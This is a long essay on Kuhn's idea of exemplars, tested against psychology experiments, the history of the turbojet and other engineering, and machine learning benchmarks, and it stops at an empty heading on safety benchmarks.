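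Frames also help to locate incommensurability. Before Kepler, astronomers tried only to predict the direction in which a planet would appear, and nobody attached physical significance to its path through space. The older frame therefore lacks the attributes that describe an orbit, so an astronomer who used it had no place to put values for them, even incorrect ones. *The Cognitive Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (Andersen, Barker and Chen, 2006) extends this approach to longer case studies, including one on how Darwin's theory affected the classification of birds.

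### Why concepts may not be enough

Bird thinks frames are useful for understanding Kuhn's late work on taxonomy but can't explain scientific revolutions in general. Kuhn used "incommensurable" and "incommensurability" only nine times in the first edition of *Structure*, and "paradigm" hundreds of times. Bird also argues that Kuhn used the example of Johnny's walk around the zoo to explain how people come to see two problems as alike, and never meant it as a theory of concepts.

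Concepts also don't seem to be made of typical examples. A typical pet is furry and a typical fish lives in the sea, but a typical pet fish is small and golden and lives in a bowl, which nobody could work out from the typical pet and the typical fish. Someone who knows nothing about ruthenium and rhodium except that they are different metals has two concepts but the same idea of what is typical of each. Perhaps typical examples only help people apply concepts quickly.

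Bird argues mainly from history that many anomalies don't involve anything hard to classify. William Harvey estimated in the seventeenth century that the heart pumps about 250 kilograms of blood a day. The accepted theory, from the ancient physician Galen, was that the liver makes this blood and the body absorbs it. No liver could make so much. The theory was in trouble because it conflicted with this numerical estimate, just as Newton's theory later conflicted with the orbit of Mercury.

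Some revolutions don't change the taxonomy either. Doctors used to think that stress and excess acid caused most stomach ulcers, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium was usually responsible. This moved ulcers from one existing class of disease to another without altering the classes. Bird also counts the discovery of the structure of DNA as a revolution, though it added new categories without forcing biologists to revise the old ones. This example is weaker than those of Harvey and the ulcers, since a revolution for Kuhn normally replaces something. Bird replies that Kuhn meant his account to cover episodes that were not obviously revolutionary, but even an inconspicuous episode can replace what came before.

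Andersen and colleagues could answer that a frame includes beliefs as constraints, so any important change of belief changes a concept. Bird objects that we would then learn very little from their theory, because nearly every discovery would count as conceptual change. Andersen and colleagues also concede that frames give only limited insight into concepts such as force, which people learn together with a law by solving problems. This is a serious gap, because Kuhn introduced exemplars to explain how students learn those concepts.

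But Bird's own account has a similar weakness. He says that American specialists dismissed Marshall's idea as rubbish because the older theory had shaped all their habits of thought. They could also state a reason, which was that the stomach seemed too acidic for bacteria. Bird allows consciously held beliefs to be part of a scientist's world if they are hard to give up. If every stubborn belief counts as a trained habit, then calling it a habit explains no more than calling it a concept did.

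Rupert Read, a philosopher influenced by Wittgenstein, rejects both approaches. He thinks it is un-Wittgensteinian to explain Kuhn with cognitive science, even when the people who do so cite Wittgenstein. Bird replies that Read and the defenders of frames both exaggerate Wittgenstein's importance to Kuhn, who added the relevant chapter late. This answers the historical claim, but a Wittgensteinian can make a different objection. An experiment may show which problems physicists treat as alike, but it can't show that they are right to do so, just as a study of how people add can't show that 7 + 5 = 12. That seems correct, so Bird can use psychology to find out how scientists reach their judgments, but he has to argue separately that the judgments are good.

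### How experts and beginners sort problems

If Kuhn is right, physics training should change which problems look alike. Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser tested this in 1981. They asked eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course to sort 24 textbook mechanics problems by how they would solve them, without working out any solutions. Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average. The undergraduates tended to group problems that mentioned the same things, such as pulleys or rotating discs. The doctoral students grouped problems by physical principle, so a block on a slope might go with a spring because both problems call for the conservation of energy.

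Kuhn would have predicted this result, but a defender of rules could have predicted it too, since the doctoral students sorted by principles they could name. They also took about 45 seconds per problem, compared with 30 for the undergraduates, which doesn't look like instant recognition. Because the study compared different people at one time, some of the difference may be due to who goes on to a doctorate rather than what they learn during it.

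Andrew Mason and Chandralekha Singh repeated the task in 2011 with three introductory classes, each with more than a hundred students, and found a much less clear pattern. Many students in the calculus-based class sorted the problems as well as graduate students did. These results suggest that expertise varies widely within each group and training produces the difference less reliably than the 1981 study implied.

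### How often people notice a likeness

In 1980, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak tested whether people would apply a solution they had just read to a different problem. The problem, from the psychologist Karl Duncker, concerns a patient with a stomach tumour. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path, and a weaker ray would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Participants had first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. A large force would set off the mines on the roads, so he divides his army into small groups that arrive by different roads at the same time.

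In one of the experiments, 92 per cent of people found the solution to the medical problem when the experimenters told them to use the story. Without this hint, only 20 per cent did, because few thought of using the story.

This counts against any version of Kuhn's account in which people who know an exemplar readily use it. But Kuhn's stuck student has the same difficulty, and Kuhn thought it took many problems to overcome. Gick and Holyoak found some support for this in 1983, when they gave people two stories with the same solution to compare. About 45 per cent then solved the medical problem without a hint, compared with 21 per cent of those who had read only one relevant story. Bird cites this work as evidence that comparing examples gives people a schema, an abstract pattern with blanks that can be filled in with the details of a new problem. A 2013 review by Louis Alfieri and colleagues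 covered 57 experiments on learning by comparing cases and found an average benefit of about half a standard deviation.

Expertise also seems to help. Laura Novick reported in 1988 that students with high mathematics scores were more likely than others to apply the solution of an earlier problem to a new one that looked different but had the same structure. This finding is closer to what Bird needs, though high scores may reflect ability as well as training.

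### Learning from worked examples

John Sweller and Graham Cooper (1985) compared two ways of learning algebra. One group of students solved pairs of similar problems. The other studied a worked solution to the first problem in each pair and solved only the second. In one experiment, the students with worked examples took an average of 32 seconds to complete the training, and the others took 186. The students with worked examples were also faster on a later test, at 44 seconds against 78, and made fewer mistakes. But they did better only on problems with the same structure as the ones they had studied.

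A 2023 review by Christina Barbieri and colleagues combined 55 studies of worked examples in mathematics and again found an average benefit of about half a standard deviation. This is good evidence that beginners learn well from solved problems. It might have surprised Kuhn, who said that students learn what a law means by doing problems, because these students learned more when they solved fewer problems themselves. Research by Slava Kalyuga, Sweller and others found that the advantage shrinks as students learn more, and that advanced students may do better solving problems themselves. Perhaps studying examples teaches a beginner the pattern, and practice turns it into a habit. This fits Bird's account, but most of the studies last only hours or days, so they don't show how years of training affect a scientist.

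The limit to problems with the same structure is harder to reconcile with Kuhn. Huygens and Bernoulli were admirable because they extended a solution to a different kind of problem. These experiments help explain how students learn the first solution, but they explain little about how scientists extend it.

### What scientists say in the laboratory

Kevin Dunbar recorded meetings at four leading molecular biology laboratories during the 1990s so that he could study scientists working on real problems rather than artificial ones. He counted 99 analogies in 16 meetings, and only two were with something outside biology. Most were with the same organism or a related one, as when a researcher compares one HIV gene with another, or HIV with Ebola. When a result was unexpected, the scientists first compared their experiment with similar ones to see whether the method was at fault. They turned to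 more distant comparisons only if the unexpected results continued.

These recordings are the best evidence in this group that working scientists reason from similar cases. They also help explain why Gick and Holyoak's participants did so badly. A biologist comparing two viruses doesn't have to notice a likeness as remote as the one between a fortress and a tumour. Bird guesses that scientists switch from near analogies to distant ones during a revolution, but two distant analogies are too few to test this.

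Dunbar's evidence is less helpful about quasi-intuitive connections. A recording captures only the comparisons that people make aloud, whereas Bird thinks that scientists usually make these inferences without noticing. Biologists may also compare related organisms because common descent makes it likely that the organisms' genes work in similar ways. In that case they are using a theory to judge which cases are alike.

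### Networks that learn from examples

Bird and the philosopher Paul Churchland both see artificial neural networks as support for Kuhn. In *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989), Churchland discussed a network that learned to tell the sonar echo of a metal cylinder, which stood in for a mine, from that of a rock. The network received each echo as 60 numbers giving its energy at different frequencies, and passed these through a layer of simple units to two outputs, one for "mine" and one for "rock". A training program repeatedly compared the outputs with the correct answer and slightly adjusted the connection strengths. Eventually the network could correctly classify about 90 per cent of echoes it had not been trained on.

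Churchland thought of the middle layer as a space in which each echo is a point. Training divides the space into a region for mines and a region for rocks, and the centre of each region corresponds to a typical example, or prototype. The network classifies a new echo by where it falls, and can do so even if part of the echo is missing. It resembles the program Kuhn described for teaching a machine to recognise swans but, unlike that program, it worked. Churchland applied the idea to science in general. On his view, to understand something is to recognise it as close to a prototype, and a scientist who changes paradigms comes to divide the space differently.

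The sonar network shows that a system can learn to classify things correctly without explicit definitions. Bird makes the same point with networks that recognise faces and filter spam. But this doesn't show that a physicist recognises a pendulum problem in the same way. The network's trainers chose the two groups it sorted echoes into, and they trained it on the same echoes hundreds of times. A student may meet a kind of problem only a few times, and once she has recognised it, she still has to work out which forces to include and explain her choice to other people.

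## Working designs as exemplars in engineering

Churchland's sonar network was engineering as well as a model of learning, and Kuhn wrote little about engineering. His remarks on it in *Structure* mostly separate it from science. His exception for medicine, technology and law, which answer to "an external social need", is on page 19 of the second edition. On page 164, he uses a related contrast to help explain why scientists solve problems so quickly. A scientist can pick problems that she has good reason to think she can solve, and "need not choose problems because they urgently need solution", whereas Kuhn thinks that engineers often must, whatever tools they have.

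An urgent problem may not be a puzzle in Kuhn's sense, because it may have no solution. He gives the example of a cure for cancer, and compares such problems to a jigsaw whose pieces come at random from two boxes (pp. 36–37). British ironmakers had a problem like this in the seventeenth century. Wood was scarce, so they tried repeatedly to smelt iron with coke instead of charcoal, but nobody had even partial success until Abraham Darby in the early eighteenth century. Rachel Laudan mentions the case in her introduction to *The Nature of Technological Knowledge* (1984), a collection she edited on whether models of scientific change also fit technology.

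Laudan's own chapter suggests that Kuhn's contrast is too sharp. She lists outside demand as only one source of engineering problems. Others come from earlier engineering, as when a device fails, or improves so much that a related device can't keep up. For example, spinners struggled to make yarn fast enough once weavers had the flying shuttle. An engineer working on such a mismatch may have as much reason to expect a solution as Kuhn's scientist does.

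### What engineers take for granted

The historian Edward Constant adapted Kuhn's account in *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980). For Constant, a technological paradigm is a community's accepted way of doing a technical task. Normal technology is improving it or extending it to harder conditions, such as fitting a piston engine with a better supercharger so it can run in thin air.

Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian, was more specific about what engineers accept. His 1990 book distinguishes a device's operational principle from its normal configuration. The operational principle, a term he took from Polanyi, is how the device's parts work together to achieve its purpose. In an aeroplane, an engine drives a fixed wing forward, and the air flowing round the wing holds it up. The normal configuration is the general arrangement that engineers agree is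 the best way to apply the principle. Before the turbojet, someone designing an aircraft engine assumed that it would have pistons and burn petrol in a four-stroke cycle, and that a competent design along these lines would probably work. This expectation is close to the assurance of a solution that Kuhn thought a puzzle needs.

Vincenti calls design radical when engineers have no such assurance. He also divides design into levels. Wikipedia's *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* lists them, from defining a project, through its overall layout and major components, down to narrow problems such as the shape of a wing section. Work can be radical at one level and normal at the others. The first jet aircraft, for example, had new engines but fairly ordinary wings and tails, which fits Rowbottom's view that people can replace one part of a matrix while keeping the rest.

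### The turbojet

Some anomalies in Constant's account are plain failures, but his most original idea is the presumptive anomaly. Engineers face one when a scientific theory implies that a device that still works well will fail under future conditions, or that a very different device would do much better.

For aircraft, the future condition was speed. A propeller blade moves forwards with the aircraft while it turns, so its tip travels through the air at

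√(v² + (πnD)²)

where v is the aircraft's speed, n is the number of turns per second and D is the propeller's diameter. Suppose a propeller 3 metres across turns 25 times a second on an aircraft flying at 30,000 feet, where sound travels at about 303 metres per second. At 250 miles per hour the tips move at 86 per cent of the speed of sound. At 500 miles per hour they move at 107 per cent, although the aircraft itself is still at only 74 per cent. Near the speed of sound the air compresses sharply, drag on the blades rises and they lose thrust. Slowing the propeller would help, but it would then have to get more thrust from each turn.

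In 1928 Frank Whittle, a 21-year-old Royal Air Force cadet, wrote a thesis about flying at 500 miles per hour in the thin air at high altitude, and in January 1930 he applied for a patent on a turbojet. In a turbojet, which needs no propeller, a compressor squeezes the incoming air, fuel burns in it, and the hot gas turns a turbine that drives the compressor before rushing out of the back. Piston-engined aircraft kept getting faster until the end of the Second World War, so Whittle was responding to a failure that had not yet happened.

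Theory could also count against the jet. *Exploring Unknown Technology*, a chapter of James Hansen's 1987 history of Langley, the American government's aeronautical laboratory, describes a 1923 report by Edgar Buckingham. He calculated that at 250 miles per hour, the highest speed anyone was then considering, a jet would burn four times as much fuel as a piston engine giving the same thrust. He saw "no prospect whatsoever" that it would be useful. He also assumed that an aircraft turbine would have to be as heavy as an industrial one. When a naval officer proposed a gas-turbine jet a few years later, Langley's engine specialists rejected it. Eastman Jacobs, who worked on aerodynamics, wanted some simple tests, but the head of the laboratory sided with the specialists.

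In 1939 Jacobs had a colleague redo Buckingham's analysis for 500 miles per hour, and this time jets looked promising. Part of the reason is simple. If the exhaust leaves at a speed w relative to the aircraft, the share of the jet's mechanical energy that goes into moving the aircraft is roughly

2v/(v + w)

A jet with an exhaust speed of 600 metres per second has a propulsive efficiency of 31 per cent at 250 miles per hour and 54 per cent at 500. Even so, Langley's engineers chose a hybrid in which a piston engine drove a fan inside a duct and burning fuel added thrust. According to Hansen, this seemed the logical choice because it modified the usual power plant instead of replacing it. They worked on the hybrid until March 1943, unaware that a German turbojet aircraft had flown in August 1939.

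Whittle had considered much the same hybrid before he thought of replacing its piston engine with a turbine. In *The structure of invention*, the economist Brian Arthur doubts that accounts of invention as variation and selection, such as Constant's, explain something as new as the turbojet. Whittle's case partly answers this objection. A presumptive anomaly shows only that the old design has a limit, but Whittle reached the new one by changing one part of a familiar arrangement, rather as Huygens started from Galileo's pendulum.

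Constant's explanation fits Whittle better than it fits Hans von Ohain, the German engineer who designed the engine that flew in 1939. According to *thesis on the development of the jet engine*, an article from Britain's Institution of Mechanical Engineers, Whittle wanted to outperform the piston engine and propeller, whereas von Ohain wanted an engine that ran smoothly. Von Ohain had trained in aerodynamics at Göttingen, so theory may well have persuaded him that a turbojet could work, but he wanted one because piston engines ran roughly, a fault that anyone could already feel.

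The history of the turbojet follows much of Kuhn's cycle. A community improved an accepted design, its specialists dismissed an alternative, and young outsiders developed it. Kuhn likewise expected new paradigms to come usually from people who were young or new to the field. But he also thought that scientists seldom give up a successful paradigm without a crisis, and piston engines were thriving when Whittle began. The trouble came from aerodynamic theory, not from any failure in the ordinary work of engine designers. The outcome also differs from Kuhn's cycle, since piston engines and propellers still power many light aircraft. A defender of Kuhn could say that engineers also still use Newton's mechanics, but they use it as an approximation to a better theory, whereas they use propellers on small aircraft because propellers are usually better than jets for that job.

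### Dosi's paradigms and the firm

Dosi (1982), in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, brought Kuhn's term "paradigm" into economics. Economists had tended to explain new technology either by customer demand or by what science makes possible. According to the STEPS Centre's summary of the paper, Dosi objected that the demand explanation treats progress as a choice among technologies that already exist, and that the science explanation leaves out economic activity. He defined a technological paradigm as a pattern for solving selected technical problems, using selected scientific principles and materials. A technological trajectory is the path of ordinary improvement within a paradigm, as engineers make better trade-offs, such as between an engine's weight and its fuel consumption. Firms, governments and markets help determine which paradigm prevails.

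Dosi's term has inherited some of Kuhn's ambiguity. A pattern of solution sounds like an exemplar, but Wikipedia's *Technological paradigm* describes the same concept as a general outlook on the problems that firms face, which is closer to a disciplinary matrix. Dosi's comparison also lacks an equivalent of Kuhn's community that communicates freely. Engineers often work for rival firms or governments that keep their best solutions secret. In 1941 American military leaders knew about Whittle's engine but didn't tell the engineers at Langley, who were competent but lacked the exemplar.

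### A solution that other people can copy

Kuhn's exemplars are mostly solutions on paper, and he says that in science a paradigm is "rarely an object for replication". Engineers, however, often replicate their exemplars. In September 1941 an American officer flew from London to the United States with drawings of Whittle's jet engine, and General Electric began copying it. Thirteen months later an American aircraft flew on two engines of Whittle's type. A firm can copy a device and use it successfully before anyone there fully understands why its designer made each choice.

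Engineers can also learn a more general lesson from a working device. The historian Thomas Hughes suggested that Elmer Sperry, who built gyroscopic stabilisers for ships and aircraft, used negative feedback as an exemplar. In negative feedback, a machine measures how far it is from the desired state and uses that difference to correct itself. Sperry could apply this to a rolling ship and then to an aeroplane, although the two have few parts in common.

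Engineers also learn how to test a device. Between 1916 and 1926, William Durand and Everett Lesley tested model propellers in a wind tunnel at Stanford, systematically varying features such as blade shape and pitch. Vincenti uses their work to show how engineers can get reliable design data when no theory is accurate enough. Durand and Lesley learned a procedure they could use on the next propeller, much as machine learning researchers reuse an automatic score. *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge* argues that methods don't fit Vincenti's categories of engineering knowledge, because their distinctive feature is explicit knowledge of how to carry out a procedure. This counts against treating all engineering skill as tacit, and it strengthens the case for listing techniques separately in the disciplinary matrix.

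Sometimes the solution is a specification, a statement of what the device must do. Pilots could tell a pleasant aircraft from a dangerous one long before engineers could say what to aim for. Vincenti traces how American engineers and test pilots turned pilots' opinions into requirements between 1918 and 1943. One requirement was a range for how hard the pilot should have to pull on the stick for each extra g, a unit of acceleration. Designers could calculate this force before anyone built the aircraft. Developers who want an AI system to do what its users intend similarly have to get from approving of behaviour to specifying it.

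### Who judges the solution

A physicist's work has to satisfy other physicists, but an engineer's must also satisfy customers, regulators and whoever pays for it. Vincenti's *The Technical Shaping of Technology* uses Edison's electric lighting to show how such constraints narrow a designer's choices. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a 100-watt lamp that runs at 10 volts draws 10 amperes and has a resistance of 1 ohm, while one that runs at 100 volts draws 1 ampere and has a resistance of 100 ohms. By the Joule-Lenz law, the heat lost in the wires depends on the square of the current, so for the same loss the second lamp can use wires with a hundredth of the copper. Ohm's law and the Joule-Lenz law allow both lamps, but copper was expensive and Edison had to compete with gas, so he needed a lamp of high resistance.

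Engineers may also judge a theory differently. *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (Vincenti, 2001) describes research engineers who run experiments to find out how well a theory will work for designers. A theory can pass this test even if everyone knows it is incomplete. The early dispute about how wings produce lift was partly about this difference. In *Paradigms*, a chapter of his book *Thomas Kuhn*, Bird asks why British theorists resisted the circulation theory, now universally accepted, even though Lord Rayleigh had published the formulae behind it in a paper on spinning tennis balls. Bloor argues that Cambridge mathematicians wanted to know how the circulation could start in an ideal fluid, while German engineers were content with a theory that let them calculate lift.

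### Whether rival designs can be compared

A critic may accept all this and still deny that engineering has anything like incommensurability. Pitt (2001) stresses in *What Engineers Know* that scientific knowledge is bound to theories and changes with them. An aircraft seems different, because people can time it over a measured course, weigh its fuel and add up its costs, whatever their theory of lift. Successive airliners improved on both of the measures that Rosenberg and Thompson use in *Technological Change and Productivity Growth in the Air Transport Industry*: speed multiplied by passenger capacity, and operating cost per passenger mile.

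Measures that suit one design can be hard to apply to another. Engineers rated piston engines by shaft power, but a turbojet's shaft drives nothing outside the engine, so they rate it by thrust. Useful power is thrust multiplied by speed, so the conversion depends on how fast the aircraft is flying. Von Ohain's engine gave about 1,100 pounds of thrust. That equals about 1,100 horsepower at 375 miles per hour, 550 at half that speed, and zero on a test stand, where the engine isn't moving. Engineers can compare the two kinds of engine at a fixed speed, but the result depends largely on which speed they choose. Buckingham and Jacobs disagreed about jets largely because they had different speeds in mind.

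Established measures can also conflict when a new design does well on only some of them. Concorde carried about 100 passengers at 1,350 miles per hour, and a Boeing 707 carried about 140 at 600. Multiplying speed by capacity gives 135,000 passenger-miles per hour for Concorde and 84,000 for the 707. But Concorde burned roughly twice as much fuel per passenger mile, and few airlines wanted it. Changing prices can reopen a comparison that seemed settled. When oil became expensive in the 1970s, American engineers returned to the propeller and gave it thin, swept-back blades that stayed efficient at around 80 per cent of the speed of sound. The presumptive anomaly therefore applied to the propellers of Whittle's day, but not to every propeller that engineers could design.

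These disputes are milder than the incommensurability Kuhn described in 1962. Everyone involved understands what speed, thrust and cost mean, so each side can follow the other's arguments. The disputes are closer to what he says about conflicts between shared values. The objection therefore shows that rival designs are mutually intelligible, but not that performance alone determines which one wins.

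Safety tests can unintentionally favour the older design. Spinardi and Slayton (2015), in *Greener Aviation Take-off (Delayed)*, note that long-range airliners have been tubes with swept wings for fifty years, with only incremental changes, and that moving to a new paradigm to cut their environmental impact would be very risky. A flying wing, which seats passengers inside a broad central body, could save fuel. But regulators require proof that everyone can leave an airliner within 90 seconds using half its exits, and it is easier to put exits near every seat in a narrow tube. Supporters of the flying wing could ask for a different test, but they would have to persuade regulators that it protected passengers as well as the old one.

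## Benchmarks and the common task framework in machine learning

Machine learning researchers settle most arguments about rival designs with a benchmark, which consists of a task, a dataset and a way of scoring the results. The task might be to transcribe recorded speech, and the score might be the percentage of words that a program gets right. Researchers train a program on one part of the data and score it on another, because it could get a perfect score on the training data by memorising it. Engineers had long judged designs by performance, but they had rarely given a single automatic score so much authority. Some researchers call this way of working a paradigm, which raises the question of whether a benchmark is an exemplar in Kuhn's sense.

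### How the common task began

The common task framework grew out of a collapse in funding. In 1966 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, wrote a pessimistic report on machine translation. Three years later he attacked speech recognition in a letter to an acoustics journal, likening its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into petrol. He thought researchers were winning money through glamour and deceit without gaining "simple, clear, sure knowledge". American funding for both fields largely ended.

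*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) uses archives, publication counts and 45 interviews to trace what happened next. In 1985 Allen Sears, a research programme manager at DARPA, the American military's research agency, had a small budget and wanted to measure what it achieved. He proposed a contest in speech recognition. The team whose program transcribed unfamiliar recordings most accurately would get the grant, and every team would have to explain its methods to the others. Charles Wayne, who had just joined DARPA from the National Security Agency, organised the first contest in 1987.

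One of the two entries, from Carnegie Mellon University, used rules the team had written for recognising speech. The other, from BBN Technologies, used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of hidden states, roughly the successive sounds of a word. The program learns from recordings how likely each state is to follow another and what each state tends to sound like. BBN won narrowly, to everyone's surprise. Five more teams joined the following year, and the hidden Markov model won easily. Such models had existed since the 1960s, but linguists who cared about theory had dismissed them as "dumb engineering".

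*From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science* (Liberman, 2016) describes the "common task" as a new way of organising research and development. The full common task framework has three parts: training data that everyone can use, competitors who all work on the same task, and an impartial referee who keeps the test data secret and scores every entry automatically. For DARPA's contests the referee was NIST, the American standards agency. DARPA later used the method for translation, fingerprint recognition and many other problems. Most of the progress came from small improvements, and error rates usually fell by a fairly constant percentage each year, towards a floor that depended on the task and the data.

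Researchers soon stopped relying on the referee. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how a graduate student, David Aha, put a collection of datasets online. Anyone could then download the test data along with the training data and score their own work.

### Which part is the exemplar

The puzzle in the 1987 contest was to transcribe the recordings, and BBN's program was a solution. Word accuracy was a standard for accepting solutions, which makes it one of Kuhn's values, though an unusually precise one. Only a solution can be an exemplar in Kuhn's sense, and the history of machine translation shows why this matters.

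At IBM, a group under Frederick Jelinek treated speech as a message that noise has garbled. The speaker has some words W in mind, and the program receives only a sound A. It looks for the words that maximise

P(W) × P(A | W)

Here P(W) is how likely someone is to say the words W, which the group estimated from large amounts of text, and P(A | W) is how likely those words are to produce the sound A. "Two tickets" and "too tickets" sound the same, so P(A | W) is the same for both, but P(W) is much higher for "two tickets".

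In the late 1980s members of the group saw that translation could be the same kind of problem. They treated a French sentence F as an English sentence E that had been garbled on its way to them, and looked for the English that maximises

P(E) × P(F | E)

They estimated the second factor from the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. Suppose "I have hunger" is 20 times as likely as "I am hungry" to be translated into French as "J'ai faim", but people write "I am hungry" 1,000 times as often. The product of the two factors is then 50 times as large for "I am hungry".

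This closely resembles Bernoulli's step from the pendulum to the water tank. The group saw that a new problem resembled one they had solved, and rewrote the same formula to fit it. They couldn't have borrowed the score too. A program can count the errors in a transcription because a recording normally has one correct version, but a sentence has many good translations. Researchers had no widely accepted automatic score for translation until 2002, when another IBM group proposed comparing short runs of words with human translations. The solution spread without the benchmark, and it gave newcomers to translation an idea of how to begin, whereas they could have learned from a score only whether they had succeeded.

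In his obituary *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman credits Jelinek with persuading researchers to adopt this model, but thinks Jelinek's promotion of competitive evaluation was even more important. Liberman may be right that competitive evaluation did more for the field, but it played a different role, which was to help researchers agree on which solutions to copy.

Researchers also do not always copy the winning entry. In 2009 Netflix paid a million dollars to the team that best predicted its customers' film ratings. The winning system combined more than a hundred models, and Netflix never put it into service. Researchers copied one of its methods, matrix factorisation, which describes each viewer and each film by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists together. Matrix factorisation made a better exemplar than the full system because people could understand and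 reuse it.

Koch and Peterson describe small gains on a benchmark as "normal science" in Kuhn's sense and large jumps as signs of major innovation, but Kuhn's distinction doesn't depend on the size of the gain. BBN's narrow win in 1987 would look like a small step on a chart, although it began the replacement of one way of studying speech with another. A large jump might come from running the same method on a bigger computer.

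A benchmark can still be an exemplar for people who design benchmarks. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) gives MMLU, a test of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, as an archetypal case. Someone who wants to test a model's knowledge of law or medicine can copy MMLU's format and scoring, though their problem is how to measure a system rather than how to build one.

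### What researchers gained

Before 1987, artificial intelligence was much like early electrical research as Kuhn described it. John McCarthy thought that machines should reason by formal logic, while Marvin Minsky thought that intelligence would emerge from many limited modules working together. They began as close colleagues but came to lead separate schools, and neither had a test that the other accepted. Speech researchers, however, changed direction after two contests. Andrew Gordon Wilson, interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), similarly says that neural networks carried a stigma until they produced striking results on a benchmark that the community broadly understood.

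This speed may be weaker evidence than it seems against Kuhn's view that supporters of rival paradigms judge by different standards. The contests showed that transcribing speech didn't require a theory of language, but they didn't show that the linguists were wrong to want one. DARPA was paying for transcription, and there was little other money at the time.

DARPA's role is harder to reconcile with Kuhn's account, since he thought that freedom from society's urgent demands helped scientists solve problems quickly. According to Koch and Peterson, AI research made its most dramatic progress largely because outsiders began choosing its problems. A defender of Kuhn could answer that DARPA also broke its problems into tasks small enough for researchers to make progress on. The agency was choosing puzzles for them, which most people with urgent problems can't do.

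Benchmarks also make the field easy to enter. A student can download a working program with its data and scoring script, change one thing and see within hours whether the score improves. This is close to how Kuhn thought students learn from solved problems, except that a program grades the work. The drawback is that the student may learn that a change works but not why.

Whether the scores measure real progress is less obvious. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, has written a book on the question, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2026). In the institute's article of the same title, he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians advise locking test data away, but machine learning researchers ignored this advice and put theirs on the internet. The risk is that people who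 can use the data repeatedly may end up selecting for luck. Suppose a hundred programs answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. The best will probably score about 54 per cent, and its developer may believe that it does better than chance, but its expected score on new questions is 50 per cent.

Hardt argues that this did so little harm because the order of the models is more reliable than their scores. When researchers retrained the leading image classifiers on a deliberately different collection of noisy pictures from the web, the classifiers ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet, the best-known image benchmark. Their accuracy figures, however, don't carry over even between similar datasets. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers should value ideas above benchmark results, cites evidence that seems to point the other way. The best-performing method often changes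 with the test set, and random variation between training runs can be larger than the reported gain. Both could be true if only large differences between models survive a change of data. That would support the adoption of hidden Markov models in 1988, but not most of the small improvements that researchers publish.

Hardt also doubts that the rankings are still so stable. Language models train on much of the internet, so one may do better than another because it has seen more material like the test. He thinks researchers can correct for this by giving every model the same extra training before testing it. It is harder to correct for the effects of combining many tasks into one ranking. Suppose a leaderboard adds up each model's ranks, and the lowest total wins. Model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on the third, so A leads with a total of 4 to B's 5. Then two weaker models join. They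 come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A's total rises to 6 and B's stays at 5, so B now leads, although neither model has changed. Okasha's argument about choosing theories by several criteria also draws on the mathematics of voting.

### What a single score leaves out

Scientists who apply all five of Kuhn's criteria have to weigh accuracy against simplicity, scope and the rest, whereas a benchmark usually measures only accuracy. Koch and Peterson illustrate the difference with the learning curve, a graph of how accuracy rises with the number of training examples. These graphs were once common in machine learning papers, and readers could see from them that one program needed fewer examples to learn than another, even if both ended up equally accurate. Tables of final scores have largely replaced them, so researchers have less reason to develop programs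 that learn from little data.

Researchers have also come to expect less explanation. When Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht accepted an award in 2017 for a paper they had written ten years earlier, they compared deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, to alchemy. They recalled that colleagues had once insisted on mathematical guarantees. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, replied that refusing a method because nobody yet understands it is like looking for car keys only under the street light. LeCun's point is good if the aim is a working system, since engineers designed reliable propellers without an adequate theory. But Durand and Lesley tested propellers under the conditions in which designers would use them. Without a theory, it is hard to know how far a benchmark result holds for data unlike the test set.

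Koch and Peterson's most serious charge is that benchmarking helped create a "monoculture". They estimated publication rates from 90,000 papers published at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018. Work on neural networks rose steeply from 2013, while work on rival methods, such as support vector machines and Bayesian models, stayed about level even though the field was growing fast. They argue that when publication depends on a record score, the safest choice is to improve the current best system slightly. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes how benchmarking and neural networks depend on each other. Benchmarks reward accuracy, at which large neural networks excel, and researchers find it harder to judge these networks in any other way because it is hard to see how they work.

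The publication figures show that the field narrowed, but they don't establish that benchmarks were the cause. Researchers had used benchmarks for 25 years while several families of methods became popular in turn. Koch and Peterson accept that faster chips, larger datasets and funding from a few technology companies were also necessary. Some rival methods may also have declined because they were worse at the tasks people cared about.

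Kuhn would probably have considered the narrowing normal. He thought a mature science makes progress because its members stop exploring alternatives. Rowbottom, who wants to keep several approaches in use, is much closer to Koch and Peterson. But Kuhn also expected concentrated work to expose the failures that eventually lead to a new approach. If researchers test only what the current approach does well, they may be slow to find those failures.

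### The judgment behind a number

When a scientist fails to solve one of Kuhn's puzzles, her colleagues blame her, but the puzzles in a benchmark can be at fault. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software, and a model succeeds if its repair passes a set of tests. Professional developers screened the problems in 2024. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had tests that reject correct repairs. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The two faults may compound each other, because a model that remembers the original repair can pass a test that a different, equally good repair would fail. Although the scoring was automatic, people had written the tests that determined which repairs counted as correct.

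A score can be ambiguous even if every question is sound, because interpreting it requires deciding what counts as part of the system being tested. Suppose a model solves 60 per cent of a set of problems when testers run it with the same software they use for every model, and 95 per cent with software its developer designed to help it keep track of its work. The lower score is better for comparing models from different companies, and the higher one for judging what the developer's whole system can do.

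### Benchmarks for safety

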